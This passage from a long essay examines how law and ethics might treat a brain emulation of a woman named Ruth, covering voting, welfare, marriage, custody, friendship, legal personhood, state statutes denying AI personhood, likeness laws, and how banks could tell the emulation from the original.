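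Schwitzgebel's being that turns into a thousand duplicates for a day is what he called a *fission/fusion monster* in an earlier blog post, *How robots and monsters might break* (2015). His *Strange Intelligence* contrasts such beings with *utility monsters*, who gain so much from what others lose that a theory of maximising happiness would sacrifice everyone else to them. A theory of equal individual rights can deal with the man with the pie, who is a kind of utility monster, but it has more trouble with beings who divide.

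In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), the law professor Ryan Calo asked whether a machine that could make ten million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each. At that rate, the copies would outnumber all American voters in less than half a minute. He had already asked in *robot rights rule* (2015) which right we should take away from such a machine, the right to copy itself or the right to take part in democracy.

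A compromise between these views may be possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Ruth's original and emulation would have half a vote each, and 1,024 copies would have 1/1,024 of a vote each. They argue that we would accept a rule like this if humans could duplicate themselves, so it needn't reflect prejudice against software.

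The rule is hard on an emulation that has to obey every law and pay full taxes. Giving it a full vote after a waiting period would help, but a year may be too short. Parents also create new voters, but they have to wait eighteen years, and the child may grow up to vote for the other party, whereas a new copy will almost certainly vote as its maker does. In his interview, Calo asks whether a machine with an adult mind from the beginning would have to wait thirty-five years to run for president. If Ruth's emulation counted its age from the scan, it would get a full vote after eighteen years, and it could have half of Ruth's vote until then. That would remove most of the incentive to make copies for votes while still giving an adult mind some representation.

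Bostrom and Shulman also consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. They accept that how a mind was created makes no difference to its moral status, but they don't think equal status always requires equal treatment. A copy with a reduced vote could fairly protest, as Backup does, that it didn't choose how it was made. Punishing the person who made it would be fairer, but wouldn't stop a million loyal copies from deciding an election.

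### Benefits and pensions

A more ordinary reason to copy oneself is money. Suppose a town divides $2.5 million a month equally among its 1,000 residents, and the $2,500 each receives is just enough for a human to live on. Running an emulation costs $1,500 a month. One resident has herself scanned and starts making copies, each of which claims a share. Every new copy can support itself until there are about 667 of them and the payment has fallen to $1,500. Each human resident is then $1,000 short every month. If the cost of running an emulation fell to $500, there could be 4,000 copies, and everyone would get $500.

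Shulman and Bostrom describe this problem for a universal basic income. Unequal payments wouldn't necessarily protect the human residents. If the town tried to do the most good with each dollar, it would favour whoever could live most cheaply, and the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. The town would have to favour humans over minds with equal status and perhaps greater need, or else restrict copying. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman note that unlimited human reproduction would also overwhelm a safety net, but only in the very long run.

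To make restrictions on reproduction seem less outrageous, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely limit this, perhaps by issuing a fixed number of permits or by making prospective parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs.

A bond paying $1,500 a month indefinitely would have cost Ruth $600,000, which is everything she owns, assuming savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation. A two-year bond would have cost only $36,000. The shorter bond seems reasonable for an emulation that can start work at once, but not if copying has pushed wages below its running costs. Neither bond would prevent copying for votes, since a rich candidate could pay for her supporters' bonds. Permits would deal with both problems, but they would also stop people who wanted a copy for harmless reasons.

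Another possibility is to make copies share a single basic income, as they would share a vote. Ruth's claimants would get $1,250 each, which isn't enough for either. A shared vote is still worth something, but half a basic income may not be enough to survive on. Limiting the number of copies beforehand would probably be better than letting people create them and then underpaying them.

Suppose Ruth's agreement leaves everything to the original. The emulation then has no money and qualifies for public support, so Ruth has in effect made the taxpayer pay for her copy. Some welfare offices already treat applicants as still owning money they gave away in order to qualify. A similar rule could make the original support the emulation first, at least for a while. But if the original falls ill, her disability benefit shouldn't also go to the emulation, which isn't ill.

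A pension that depends on contributions is more like the brother's debt. If Ruth paid in for thirty years, both women remember doing so, but the fund received only one set of contributions. If it has kept her money in an account, they can divide the account. A promise to pay her $2,000 a month from sixty-five until she dies is harder to divide. The fund would have based that promise on how long people usually live. If she lived to eighty-five, it would pay $480,000.

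Giving each woman $1,000 a month for life could pay the emulation far more than the original, because the emulation might run for a century after its pension starts. It would then collect $1.2 million, on top of the $240,000 paid to the original if she lived for twenty years. The fund could avoid this by paying the emulation its half only while the original was alive. Over those twenty years, the women would get $480,000 between them, which is what the fund had promised Ruth.

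## Spouses, children and friends

Suppose Ruth and her husband, Paul, have been married for twelve years and have a nine-year-old daughter, Hannah. A pension fund can pay two women $1,000 a month each without distinguishing between them, but Paul cares which is which, and he can't be divided. The sealed bids that worked for the violin wouldn't work for him, because he doesn't have to go with the higher bidder. On Tuesday the emulation loves Paul and Hannah as much as Ruth did on Monday, but neither Paul nor Hannah has agreed to anything.

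In the Branch-Line Case, the replica consoles the dying traveller by promising to love his wife and bring up the children with her. Parfit doesn't ask what the wife thinks of this. In a later version, Parfit (1987) adds that the traveller's friends and relatives might never find out that the replica was somebody else. The wife would then think that her husband had come home from Mars, so she wouldn't have agreed to accept anyone new.

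If the traveller lives, his wife will soon realise that she has two husbands, and the replica can keep his promise only if someone gives him a place in the family.

### Mary Smith and Greta Garbo

Bernard Williams imagined a machine that prints many copies of a woman called Mary Smith. He called each copy a token of one person-type, and Parfit quotes at length Williams's account of how this would affect love. The copies start out alike but become less so as each has different experiences. A man might come to love one of them for what she had become, "despite the fact that she was a Mary Smith". He could be surer of whom he loved as the differences between the copies grew.

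If a man loved the type Mary Smith, and not one particular Mary Smith, he would visit a run-down one nearby rather than see none. An opera lover goes to a poor provincial *Figaro* for the same reason. Williams thought that much of what we call loving a person would break down in such a case. He admitted that it would be grotesquely misleading to say that loving a person is basically loving a body, but he thought the alternatives were no better.

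Paul could come to love a type rather than an individual without meaning to. Suppose he calls the original while away for work, but she is in a meeting, so he calls the emulation instead. Over video he can't see or hear any difference. If he doesn't mind which of them he gets, he is treating them as interchangeable instances of Ruth, and both might reasonably be hurt.

Parfit agrees that coexisting replicas would threaten love, but denies that love must therefore be for a body. He describes a community, borrowed from Thomas Nagel, in which everybody over thirty uses a replicator once a year. The machine destroys the old body and makes a younger one, and nobody makes two. Parfit imagines falling in love with Mary Smith there, and says that he would and should love her replica. If he didn't, he might be assuming that identity is a deep further fact that the machine fails to preserve, or that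 replication is nearly as bad as death, and he thinks both assumptions are false. He might instead have been obsessed with her body, but her identical twin's body would have satisfied that obsession equally well. If none of these explanations applies, his love has stopped for no reason, and he thinks love shouldn't stop without one.

Mary's twin couldn't take her place in ordinary love, because she wasn't there for the months or years that Mary and her lover spent together. Mary's replica wasn't there either, but she has full quasi-memories of that time, and Parfit thinks that is enough.

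He then imagines fifty replicas of Greta Garbo at thirty, all alive at once. A man could love the type, but a type is an abstract object, like the number nine, and could not love him back. If he and one of the replicas fell in love, the history they came to share would shift his love from the type to her.

Ruth's family is in neither situation. If the scan had killed her, Parfit would presumably have told Paul to love the emulation. Since she survived, Parfit's argument seems to give Paul reason to care about both women at first, and then increasingly about the one he lives with. But Parfit says of the claim that he ought to love the replica, "This is not the 'ought' of morality." On this view, a man who fails to love her has an inferior kind of love but hasn't wronged her. So even if Parfit is right about love, the emulation can't demand that Paul love her.

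### Twelve years together

Some philosophers would say that Paul's reason for loving Ruth is the life they have had together. Niko Kolodny's thesis is that "one's reason for loving a person is one's relationship to her" (quoted in a blog post, *On "Love as Valuing a Relationship"*, 2007). Lanham's *Is Unconditional Love Possible* takes from Kolodny the idea that the relationship must be ongoing and that two particular people must share its past. This view explains why Paul wouldn't exchange Ruth for a funnier accountant. It doesn't settle how he should feel about the emulation, because people who disagree about identity will also disagree about whether he and the emulation share a past.

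Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, defends Robert Kraut's comparison between love and proper names. A name may first attach to somebody because she fits a description, but afterwards it refers to her and not to anyone else who fits. Similarly, Paul may have fallen in love with Ruth because of her jokes, but he loves Ruth herself. By Kraut's test, Paul loved a set of qualities if he would accept an exact duplicate in her place. Grau says that a duplicate has only a kind of simulated history. He accepts that a man might well fall in love with one, but thinks it would be a mistake to transfer his old love to the duplicate as if nothing had changed.

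In a note, Grau observes that fission is different, since both later people have the same past. So Paul can't get an answer from Grau's view until we know whether Ruth's scan is more like fission or more like making a duplicate. If only the original is Ruth, the emulation remembers a wedding it didn't attend, but if Wiley or Lewis is right, it was there, and Paul has loved it for twelve years.

Milligan argues in *The Duplication of Love's Reasons* that the reasons for loving a person and the reasons for loving their duplicate can partly differ. His example comes from Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean sends a widower called Kelvin a duplicate of his dead wife. Some of Kelvin's reasons for love apply only to his wife, who was there when he was weak and came to love him through her own agency. Others, such as her sense of humour, apply to both women. And some apply only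 to the duplicate, who is vulnerable in a way his wife never was and shares his strange predicament on the space station.

Milligan also thinks that the duplicate loves Kelvin at once, because she arrives with his wife's feelings. Kelvin can't love her until he gets to know her, because it takes time for one person's contentment to depend on how another is doing. If Milligan is right, the emulation already loves Paul on Tuesday, while Paul has at most some reasons to start loving it.

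His point about agency seems weaker as time passes. The emulation did not choose to wake up in love with Paul, but it could fall out of love with him within months. If it still loves him after five years, that is as much its own doing as the original's love is hers.

A defender of the emulation might prefer a theory like Lord's in *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* (2026), on which people's qualities give us reasons to love them. Paul would then have nearly the same reasons to love both women on Tuesday. But reasons to love someone don't oblige him to marry her, since several of his colleagues probably have lovable qualities too and he has no obligation to marry them.

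### Who is married to Paul

Ulrich asks in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, "Who is married to your wife?" He suggests that it could be whoever is spatially continuous with the person who married her, or that all the copies could be equally married to her. The main views about Ruth's property have different consequences for Paul, and these consequences differ most if the original then dies.

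| View | Paul's wife on Tuesday | If the original dies on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | The original | He is a widower and may remarry |
| Both are equal successors | Both, if the law allows it | He still has a wife |
| The two are one legal person | Ruth, who has a body and a server | His marriage continues, and he can't remarry without a divorce |
| An agreement decides | Whoever he and Ruth named, if the law allows it | Whatever they agreed |

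The simplest course is for the original to stay married to Paul. He goes on living with the woman he lived with before, and no paperwork is needed. He would probably choose this too, and his preference matters more here than it did for the house. If he would rather be with the emulation, he can ask for a divorce and then marry the emulation where the law allows it.

He might want to one day. Ulrich tells a story about someone whose robotic copy has adventures in space and keeps getting better bodies, while the original grows frail and begins to feel that the copy has the better life. In thirty years, Ruth's original will be in her seventies, and the emulation may still look on the screen as she did on the day of the scan. The original has reason to fear the emulation even if the law recognizes only her as his wife.

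Extending the marriage to both women would respect the emulation's memory of its vows, but it would give Paul a second wife he never agreed to. If the emulation then copied itself ten times, the same rule would give him twelve wives. On the multiple occupancy view, two women took the vows at the wedding, so Paul already had two wives without knowing it. Lewis's way of counting avoids the conclusion that he was a bigamist, because it gives only one bride at the wedding. Now that there are two women, Paul can fairly say that he agreed to share his life with only one at a time.

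Paul should also be free to refuse the emulation without penalty. If it counted as his wife of twelve years and he refused it, it might claim maintenance, as a divorced wife can. He would then be supporting both the original and the emulation because of a scan he may have opposed. Ruth's brother owed $100,000 in total, however many successors she had, and by the same reasoning Paul agreed to support only one wife.

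Sandberg raised these questions, and predicted "messy divorces", in the 2002 message that introduced the copyhood. He guessed that in some countries a marriage would automatically join whole copyhoods, while in others it would join only individuals. In the latter, if he copied himself, the authorities would annul his marriage, and he, his copy and his wife would have to register a new partnership of three.

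This scheme has the great merit of requiring Paul's agreement before he acquires another wife. But an annulment usually means that a marriage was never valid, and Ruth's was valid. Divorce would be more accurate, but if Paul signed the divorce papers and then refused to join the partnership of three, the original Ruth would have lost her husband because she had a brain scan. It would be safer to keep the old marriage in force until all three had signed the new partnership agreement.

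A partnership of three would also make the original and the emulation each other's spouses. They might have to support each other and go to court to separate, and they might inherit from each other. Perhaps they would like that, since they would know each other better than most couples. If not, the law could let Paul have a separate marriage to each of them.

Treating the original and the emulation as one legal person avoids re-registration, but the emulation could then file for divorce as Ruth and leave the original divorced. An agreement before the scan could prevent some of these problems, but Paul would have to sign it too, because Ruth alone can't decide whom he stays with, as she can decide who gets the savings. He might promise to talk to the emulation every week for the first year, and a decent man would try to keep that promise, but no sensible court would enforce it.

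Ulrich also asks what happens if both spouses are copied. Suppose Paul has a scan on the same day. The two originals stay together at home, and the two emulations wake up on a server, in love with each other and remembering the same wedding. Under any rule that left the marriage with the originals, the emulations would need to marry again, but neither would have to persuade a reluctant spouse. This might be the kindest arrangement for his spouse's emulation if Paul wants a scan for his own sake. If he doesn't, kindness to that emulation would be a bad reason to create a second Paul. Both emulations would also miss Hannah, and nobody should copy a nine-year-old to comfort them.

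### What the emulation has lost

The emulation remembers putting Hannah to bed on Sunday, and on Tuesday it learns that another woman will do it from now on. This could devastate the emulation even if, as a defender of the original might say, it can't lose a family it never had. A woman who woke from a coma and learned that her husband and child had been a dream would be devastated, though she had never had either. The emulation is better off than she is because Paul and Hannah are real and it can call them, but worse off because it has to watch somebody else live with them.

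Another family would not fully compensate the emulation for losing its own. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* contrasts a lost book, for which another copy is often full compensation, with a dead beloved, for whom no other person is. A payment of $300,000 would not replace Hannah either, though money can pay for the emulation's server and perhaps a counsellor.

If the clinic could remove the emulation's love for Paul and Hannah before starting it, that might spare it a good deal of pain. But Parfit says he would greatly regret ceasing to love the people he loves, even if the change left his psychological continuity unbroken. Ruth would probably feel the same on Monday. An emulation that didn't care about her daughter would also be a poor result for her, since she paid to have her mind copied.

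The loss is a strong reason for Ruth to think carefully before the scan, and for the clinic to talk to her family as well as to her. It also gives Paul a reason to be gentle. He could tell the emulation himself that he is staying with the original, and answer its questions. But the loss does not give the emulation a right to his company, since we let people leave a marriage even though leaving often causes terrible grief.

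### Hannah

Hannah is nine and other people decide whom she sees, so whether she owes anyone her company is a different question. Those people also have duties to her. It helps to distinguish Ruth's duties to Hannah from any claim to bring her up.

If the emulation claims to be Hannah's mother, it should also accept a mother's duties, such as helping to pay for Hannah's braces. It would give up its best argument for being treated as her mother if it said that it came into existence on Tuesday and owes her nothing. As with the brother's debt, Hannah isn't due two full sets of support merely because Ruth had a scan. But courts commonly base child support on the parents' earnings, so a second earner might leave her better off.

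Duties of care are harder to divide. Only the original can drive Hannah to the hospital. The emulation can help her with fractions, or read to her when Paul and the original are out, and may do both more patiently than someone who has been at work all day.

Most family courts decide custody by asking what would be best for the child, not by rewarding past parenting. This makes the emulation's identity less important than it was in the dispute over the house. A judge could doubt that the emulation is Ruth and still let it see Hannah, just as judges sometimes let grandparents see a child. If the visits were making Hannah miserable, the judge could refuse them even when convinced that the emulation was Ruth.

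Hannah's interests clearly favour leaving her where she is, with Paul and the original, and giving those two the final say. If she needs an operation and her two mothers disagree, the surgeon can't wait for them to settle who is Ruth. Treating the women as one legal person is a poor solution here, since either could sign a consent form as Ruth after the other had refused.

Contact is harder to judge. The emulation loves Hannah and knows that she is afraid of dogs but won't admit it. But it is also grieving, and a nine-year-old might feel that she had to console it, or that talking to it was disloyal to the mother at home. The nearest examples are stepchildren and children with open adoptions, but none of them has two mothers who both remember giving birth to her. A cautious judge might start with an hour a week, with Paul in the room, and ask Hannah after three months whether she wanted to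 continue. If she were sixteen, her answer should largely decide it.

The emulation's claim could grow stronger with time. According to the philosopher Nina Brewer-Davis, Kolodny holds that a history of encounters gives people in a relationship special reasons to favour one another. If the emulation helps Hannah with her homework for five years, it will have such a history with her, whether or not the years before the scan count as its own. By then, breaking off the calls would hurt Hannah too, and some American states let a person who has acted as a parent ask for contact. An original who wants to keep the emulation out of the family therefore has a reason, though an unpleasant one, to say so early.

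If the original keeps everything, the emulation has no parental rights. If both women are equal successors, Hannah could have three legal parents, which California already allows in some cases. Ruth's agreement could state her wishes, but a court could overrule it because parents can't bargain away their child's best interests.

If the original dies, the replica's promise in Parfit's story becomes a good one again. Paul, as Hannah's father, would still be in charge, but he could ask the emulation what Ruth had planned for her. Hannah might badly want to hear her mother's voice. She might also find it unbearable, and it would be cruel to make her listen.

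### Friends

Friendship is easier to share than marriage, since people can have several friends. Ruth's oldest friend, Carol, could have dinner with the original on Thursday and talk to the emulation on Sunday. If Carol has only one free evening a month, the original and the emulation will have to take turns or see her together.

Carol's reasons for keeping up with the emulation may be better than Paul's for marrying it. Grau discusses Hugh LaFollette's example of a woman who meets someone with the same traits as her friend. LaFollette says she wouldn't drop her friend for the double, because she and her friend share years of experiences and settled ways of getting on. Grau points out that an exact duplicate would have copies of those memories and would get on with her in the same way. He thinks love for a particular person needs more than this. But much of what Carol likes about Ruth is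 the conversation, and she can have that with either Ruth or the emulation.

Carol may still find the emulation too familiar at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Annette Baier's view that people who love each other give one another permission to feel things that others may not, such as amusement at each other's embarrassment. The emulation remembers Carol giving Ruth that permission, so it will tease Carol about her driving. If Carol thinks of it as a new person, she may want it to earn that permission itself.

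Carol's obligations to the emulation depend partly on what she promised Ruth. Suppose she told Ruth that she could always stay in the spare room. The emulation has no use for a room, but it might reasonably ask for help finding work instead. Carol should at least hear it out and tell it honestly whether she wants to stay in touch. She doesn't have to pretend that nothing has happened, and if the calls upset her, she can let the friendship lapse, as people do with friends who have changed.

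Ruth's two claimants also have obligations to Carol. If Carol told Ruth on Sunday that she was thinking of leaving her husband, two people now know, and both should keep it secret. Each should also say which one she is when she calls, because Carol can't tell them apart on a video call. Carol may be happy to confide in either, but she should be able to choose.

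## Accounts, proof of identity and present law

Carol can ask which woman is calling, and she will probably get an honest answer. Ruth's bank needs better evidence, because an account holds $300,000 and a caller may have a reason to lie. The bank also needs to know whose instructions the law allows it to follow. If the two claimants appeared today, it would have to follow those of the original.

### If the two appeared today

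A chain of records connects Ruth's rights to one human body. A registrar recorded her birth, the passport office relied on the birth certificate, and the bank copied the passport when she opened her account. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* quotes the United Nations definition of legal identity, which lists "name, sex, place and date of birth" among the basic facts. An authority grants this identity when it registers a birth and ends it when it registers a death. Nobody has registered Ruth's death, and the woman at home matches the passport photograph, so she would keep the house, the savings, the job, the vote and the marriage without having to argue for them.

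The emulation would sincerely give the same name, sex, place and date of birth as Ruth. Those facts identify one person only because registrars assume that each baby they register will grow up as one human being. Identical twins get two entries because there are two babies to register. No registrar has a procedure for adding a second holder to Ruth's entry forty years later.

The emulation couldn't take its claim to court. Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard report in their November 2025 paper on future AI systems that AI is legally an object wherever the question has been decided. People can own an object, but it can't own anything, sue anyone or owe anyone money. A dog has the same status, so if it bites someone, the owner pays. A gift of $300,000 to the emulation would therefore fail, because the emulation couldn't own the money. The emulation itself would probably belong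 to the clinic or to the original, depending on the contract. If the original and Paul divorced, his lawyer might list it as a marital asset.

The emulation wouldn't own its new work either. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, Marinotti and Lubin point out that the US Copyright Office registers only works created by a human being. But in 2020 a court in Shenzhen held that stories from a program called Dreamwriter were original enough for copyright, and gave the rights to Tencent, the company behind the program. If Ruth's emulation wrote a novel, an American court might decide that nobody owned it, while a Chinese court might give the rights to the clinic.

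A lawyer could try to free the emulation with a petition for habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. *Law's Shifting Circles* (Leshem, 2026), a history of what American law has treated as deserving moral concern, mentions suits of this kind for two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, and an elephant called Happy. New York's highest court rejected Happy's case in 2022, holding that the procedure protects the liberty of human beings. Unlike the animals, the emulation could tell the judge what it wanted, but under that ruling it would still have to show that it was a human being.

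### Legal personhood and a separate record

The emulation has neither legal personhood nor a legal identity of its own, and gaining one wouldn't give it the other. It can't hold rights without personhood, and without its own identity, nobody could tell from official records whether a right belonged to it or to the original.

The law professor Patrick Hubbard, in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), deals with personhood. He asks what should happen if an artifact, such as a large computer system, asks people to treat it as a person and not as property. He would grant the request if it had three capacities:

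- it can interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication
- it has a sense of being a self and cares about carrying out its own plan of life
- it can live in a community with others, at least on the basis of mutual self-interest

The emulation should pass the test on its first morning, since it would have whatever capacities Ruth had on Monday. In Hubbard's view, an entity that passes is entitled to own itself unless there is a very good reason to refuse. Self-ownership would end the clinic's ownership of the emulation and presumably let it keep its wages. But passing would only show that the emulation is a person, not that it is Ruth. Hubbard also leaves open which civil and political rights such an entity should have.

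Alexander, Simon and Pinard also distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates *fictional* persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them. It recognises *non-fictional* persons, such as human beings, who exist whether or not anybody registers them. Grandpa would still be a person after a court dissolved his art supply business. They think a company is the wrong form for an AI system that people want to treat as a companion or a colleague, because the company would be the person and the system would remain an object with no right to control the company. Ruth's emulation could likewise have a company with a bank account and still be part of that company's equipment.

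They tentatively conclude that the law should recognise some future systems as non-fictional persons. They argue this without assuming that such systems are conscious. They expect the law to contradict itself if people want to marry AI systems, leave them money or free them while these systems are still legally objects. Deciding which systems qualify would be hard, but they point to the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed profoundly about what a refugee was but agreed on a definition that officials still use.

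An emulation should be an easier case for personhood than most. According to Alexander, Simon and Pinard, there is near consensus that a being is a person if it is sentient and able to act on moral reasons. Anyone who accepts that Ruth's emulation is conscious has little reason to doubt that it can act on moral reasons, because it reproduces her brain and she can.

An emulation recognised by law as a person would still need a document to prove its identity to a bank. Alexander, Simon and Pinard suggest that a court or government office issue AI systems an "existence certificate", modelled on a passport or nationality certificate, since most of them aren't born. The useful entries would be those Ruth doesn't share, such as the date of the scan and a new name or number, because her birth details wouldn't tell the two apart. The certificate wouldn't make the emulation a citizen. Although the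 emulation would remember voting for twenty years, it couldn't vote or hold office without a nationality.

An emulation could also be registered without being a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that every copy of an AI agent have its own entry in a register, under the authority of one responsible legal person. The control system would block transactions from any unregistered copy. If the emulation were registered this way, a shop could tell it from the original, but it would be acting as her agent and spending her money.

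Arbel and colleagues call the connection between an AI's act and a responsible human *thin* identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. *Thick* identity distinguishes one AI from another, so that a penalty or payment reaches the right one. Registering the emulation under the original's name would be enough to make somebody pay for its mistakes, but an emulation that wanted to be paid itself would need thick identity.

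| The emulation's status | Could it own its wages? | Could a bank tell it from the original by its records? |
|---|---|---|
| An unregistered object, as now | No | No |
| A registered copy under a responsible person | No | Yes |
| A person with no record of its own | Yes, in principle | No |
| A person with an existence certificate | Yes | Yes |

Even in the last row, the emulation has no claim to Ruth's house. It could own a house if it bought one or if the original gave it hers.

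Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, describes a rule that would produce this result. The law would immediately treat the emulation as the original's adult descendant, with full personhood, the same surname and a different first name. The emulation would be responsible for its own acts but have no share in the original's copyrights, patents or seats on company boards. This is kinder than another of his proposals, to keep the emulation paused until the original dies.

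He also considers treating the emulation as an adolescent for three to five years, with the original countersigning most of what it does. But he points out that if somebody uploaded a five-year-old, the emulation could be a legal adult when the original was only ten.

Muzyka rightly warns that an emulation would have a motive to kill the original if it simply took over her rights when she died. Giving both of them exactly Ruth's rights would be dangerous too. If the original fell into a coma, the emulation could, as Ruth, tell the hospital to turn off the ventilator. Muzyka says this might count as suicide, as euthanasia, or as discarding a faulty organ after a transplant. If the two had separate names, the doctors would at least know the instruction hadn't come from their patient.

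### Statutes that deny AI personhood

At least four American states have passed laws that would make recognition harder. North Dakota's 2023 statute excludes "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code. It passed 47 to 0 in the state senate and 85 to 5 in the house. Idaho's statute has a very similar list. Utah's, from 2024, forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI, inanimate objects or bodies of water, among other things. Leshem also cites a Tennessee provision that focuses on AI, and bills in Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Washington and California. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a state representative announced a bill in September that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to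 avoid criminal liability.

None of the wording quoted here mentions emulations. Muzyka jokes that anyone who can afford an upload can also afford lawyers to prove that "this here talking box contains a human being". The emulation's lawyer could argue that it isn't artificial intelligence, because nobody designed its mind. The best-known federal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but nobody gave the emulation its objectives, which it has because Ruth had them.

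The argument might succeed against a law that mentions only AI. In North Dakota, Idaho and Utah, the emulation would also have to fall outside the term "inanimate object", which a judge could easily apply to a server. The sponsor of North Dakota's bill said he wanted to reserve personhood for human beings, and its supporters warned about robots, machines and computers. A judge who looked at the law's purpose would probably exclude the emulation, though one who thought of it as Ruth in a new body might not. Even a win would only remove an obstacle, since no American statute gives an emulation rights.

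The Ohio bill goes further and would forbid anyone to regard an AI system as having consciousness or self-awareness. If the bill covered emulations, it would settle by law the dispute between functionalists and biological theorists over whether an emulation can be conscious.

All these laws favour the original, but for reasons unrelated to the merits of her claim, since an emulation of a woman who had died would be just as badly off. The laws also make the server's location important. If the original lives in one state and the clinic moves the emulation to a data centre in Boise, somebody will have to decide whether Idaho's law applies. Alexander, Simon and Pinard mention the same puzzle, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about a robot whose body and computer are in different places.

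Leshem thinks that legislators who divide the world into persons and property overlook a status between the two. American law has long protected some objects, such as churches, flags and corpses, because of their connection with God, the country or human beings. She calls such objects *epipersons* when the law treats them as having a dignity of their own, and suggests the same status for AI systems that aren't sentient. These systems would have enforceable interests and nobody could treat them as ordinary property, but they wouldn't have full human rights.

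Muzyka had considered a similar idea, protecting uploads from desecration as the law protects human remains. This would suit a backup file of Ruth that nobody has run, but it is too little for a conscious emulation. A ban on mutilation would not free the emulation from the kind of family Muzyka imagines, who can't let go of a dead relative and switch the emulation on for birthdays and holidays.

### Whose face the emulation has

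Other laws concern the emulation's appearance and voice. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. It would also require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed hadn't licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, so it remains a proposal (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

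The version of the bill introduced in 2025 defined a digital replica as a newly created, highly realistic electronic representation of an individual's voice or visual likeness, in a recording or transmission in which that individual didn't appear. It defined an individual as a human being, living or dead. Ruth's mind is neither a voice nor a likeness, so the bill wouldn't cover the emulation's thinking or sending emails. But if the emulation posted a video with Ruth's face and voice, the video would fit the definition quite well. The original could say that she never appeared in it. The emulation would answer that it did, but under the bill its appearance would count only if it was a human being.

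The original could license her likeness to the emulation, perhaps in the form she signed at the clinic. The 2025 version limited licences from living adults to ten years, so the emulation would then need new permission to use the only face it remembers having. Its position might be worse after her death, because the right would pass to her heirs. If she left the right to Paul and he found the resemblance painful, he could object to the emulation's videos.

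Denmark's government proposed a similar protection in 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. People could object if somebody made realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice available to the public without their consent, and the protection would last for fifty years after death. Because it covers only imitations made public, it would apply to an advertisement for the emulation's accountancy practice but not to a video call to Hannah.

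Both proposals would favour the original because they give the right to the human being whom the replica resembles. Neither was written with a conscious replica in mind. The burden on the emulation would be fairly light, though, since it could use another face and voice in public, which would also let clients know which woman they had hired.

### What you know, what you have and what you are

Banks and websites check a customer's identity using something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone or bank card; or a physical trait, such as her face or fingerprint. Cautious institutions ask for two of these, so that a thief who learns the password still can't get in.

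The emulation knows everything that Ruth knew on Monday, so the first kind of test, which uses security questions, cannot tell them apart. Suppose that Ruth answers a security question correctly 95 percent of the time and a stranger guesses it 5 percent of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that the caller is Ruth rather than a stranger by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Five correct answers, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 19⁵, about 2.5 million. But the emulation also answers correctly 95 percent of the time, so each correct answer multiplies the odds between it and Ruth by 0.95/0.95, or 1. However many questions the bank asks, it learns nothing about which of them is calling. Wrong answers don't help either, because if Ruth had forgotten the name of her first teacher by Monday, the emulation will have forgotten it too.

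Questions about events since the scan could distinguish the original from the emulation. The original knows what she bought at the supermarket on Tuesday, but the emulation doesn't, unless it can log in to the account and read the statement.

The second kind of test works better. Ruth's phone, card and passport are in her handbag at home, and the emulation can't pick them up. But many services don't always require these items. They send a code by email, and the emulation can read Ruth's email. They let a customer restore her saved login keys from an online backup if she knows the password. A phone company may move her number to a new handset if she calls and answers some questions, and the emulation will answer them correctly.

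The emulation has no fingers or eyes, so it fails any bodily test that a clerk carries out in person. Over a network, such a test checks only data, such as an image of a face from a camera or a recording of a voice from a microphone. Criminals already use deepfakes to deceive these checks, and the emulation would do it better than they do, because it would pause, frown and laugh as Ruth does.

| Test | At a bank branch | Online or by phone |
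|---|---|---|
| What you know | Both pass | Both pass |
| What you have | Only the original passes | The emulation fails unless it can get in through email, a backup or the phone company |
| What you are | Only the original passes | The emulation may pass a face or voice check |

Proof of identity is weakest in remote dealings, because the bank never sees the body that distinguishes Ruth from her emulation. Ruth's grandmother knew her bank manager and could easily have proved that she was the one with a body, but Ruth may not have visited a branch for years. Many of her dealings with her employer, her clients and the tax office are also remote, and the emulation could take over most of them on Tuesday without anyone noticing.

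### New keys, a dated certificate and notice to the bank

On Tuesday morning, both women will probably think of changing the bank password, and whoever does it first locks the other out. The emulation doesn't have to stop to eat and may run faster than a human brain, so it could well do it first.

Ruth can prevent this race on Monday by buying a hardware key, a small device that an account requires in addition to the password. Both she and the emulation would remember where she put it, but only one of them could plug it in. She should also switch off every account recovery method that relies on what she knows, because the emulation could otherwise report the key lost and use that knowledge to regain access.

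The emulation needs a key too if anybody is to trust it. A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The owner signs messages with the private key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key. The clinic should create a separate pair for each woman after the scan, because both would remember any secret Ruth had memorised beforehand. The original's private key could be in a chip on a card. The emulation's should be in a security chip on its server, because anyone who copied the emulation's file would also copy a key stored in it. When a caller says she is Ruth, the bank sends her a random number to sign, then checks which woman's public key matches the signature.

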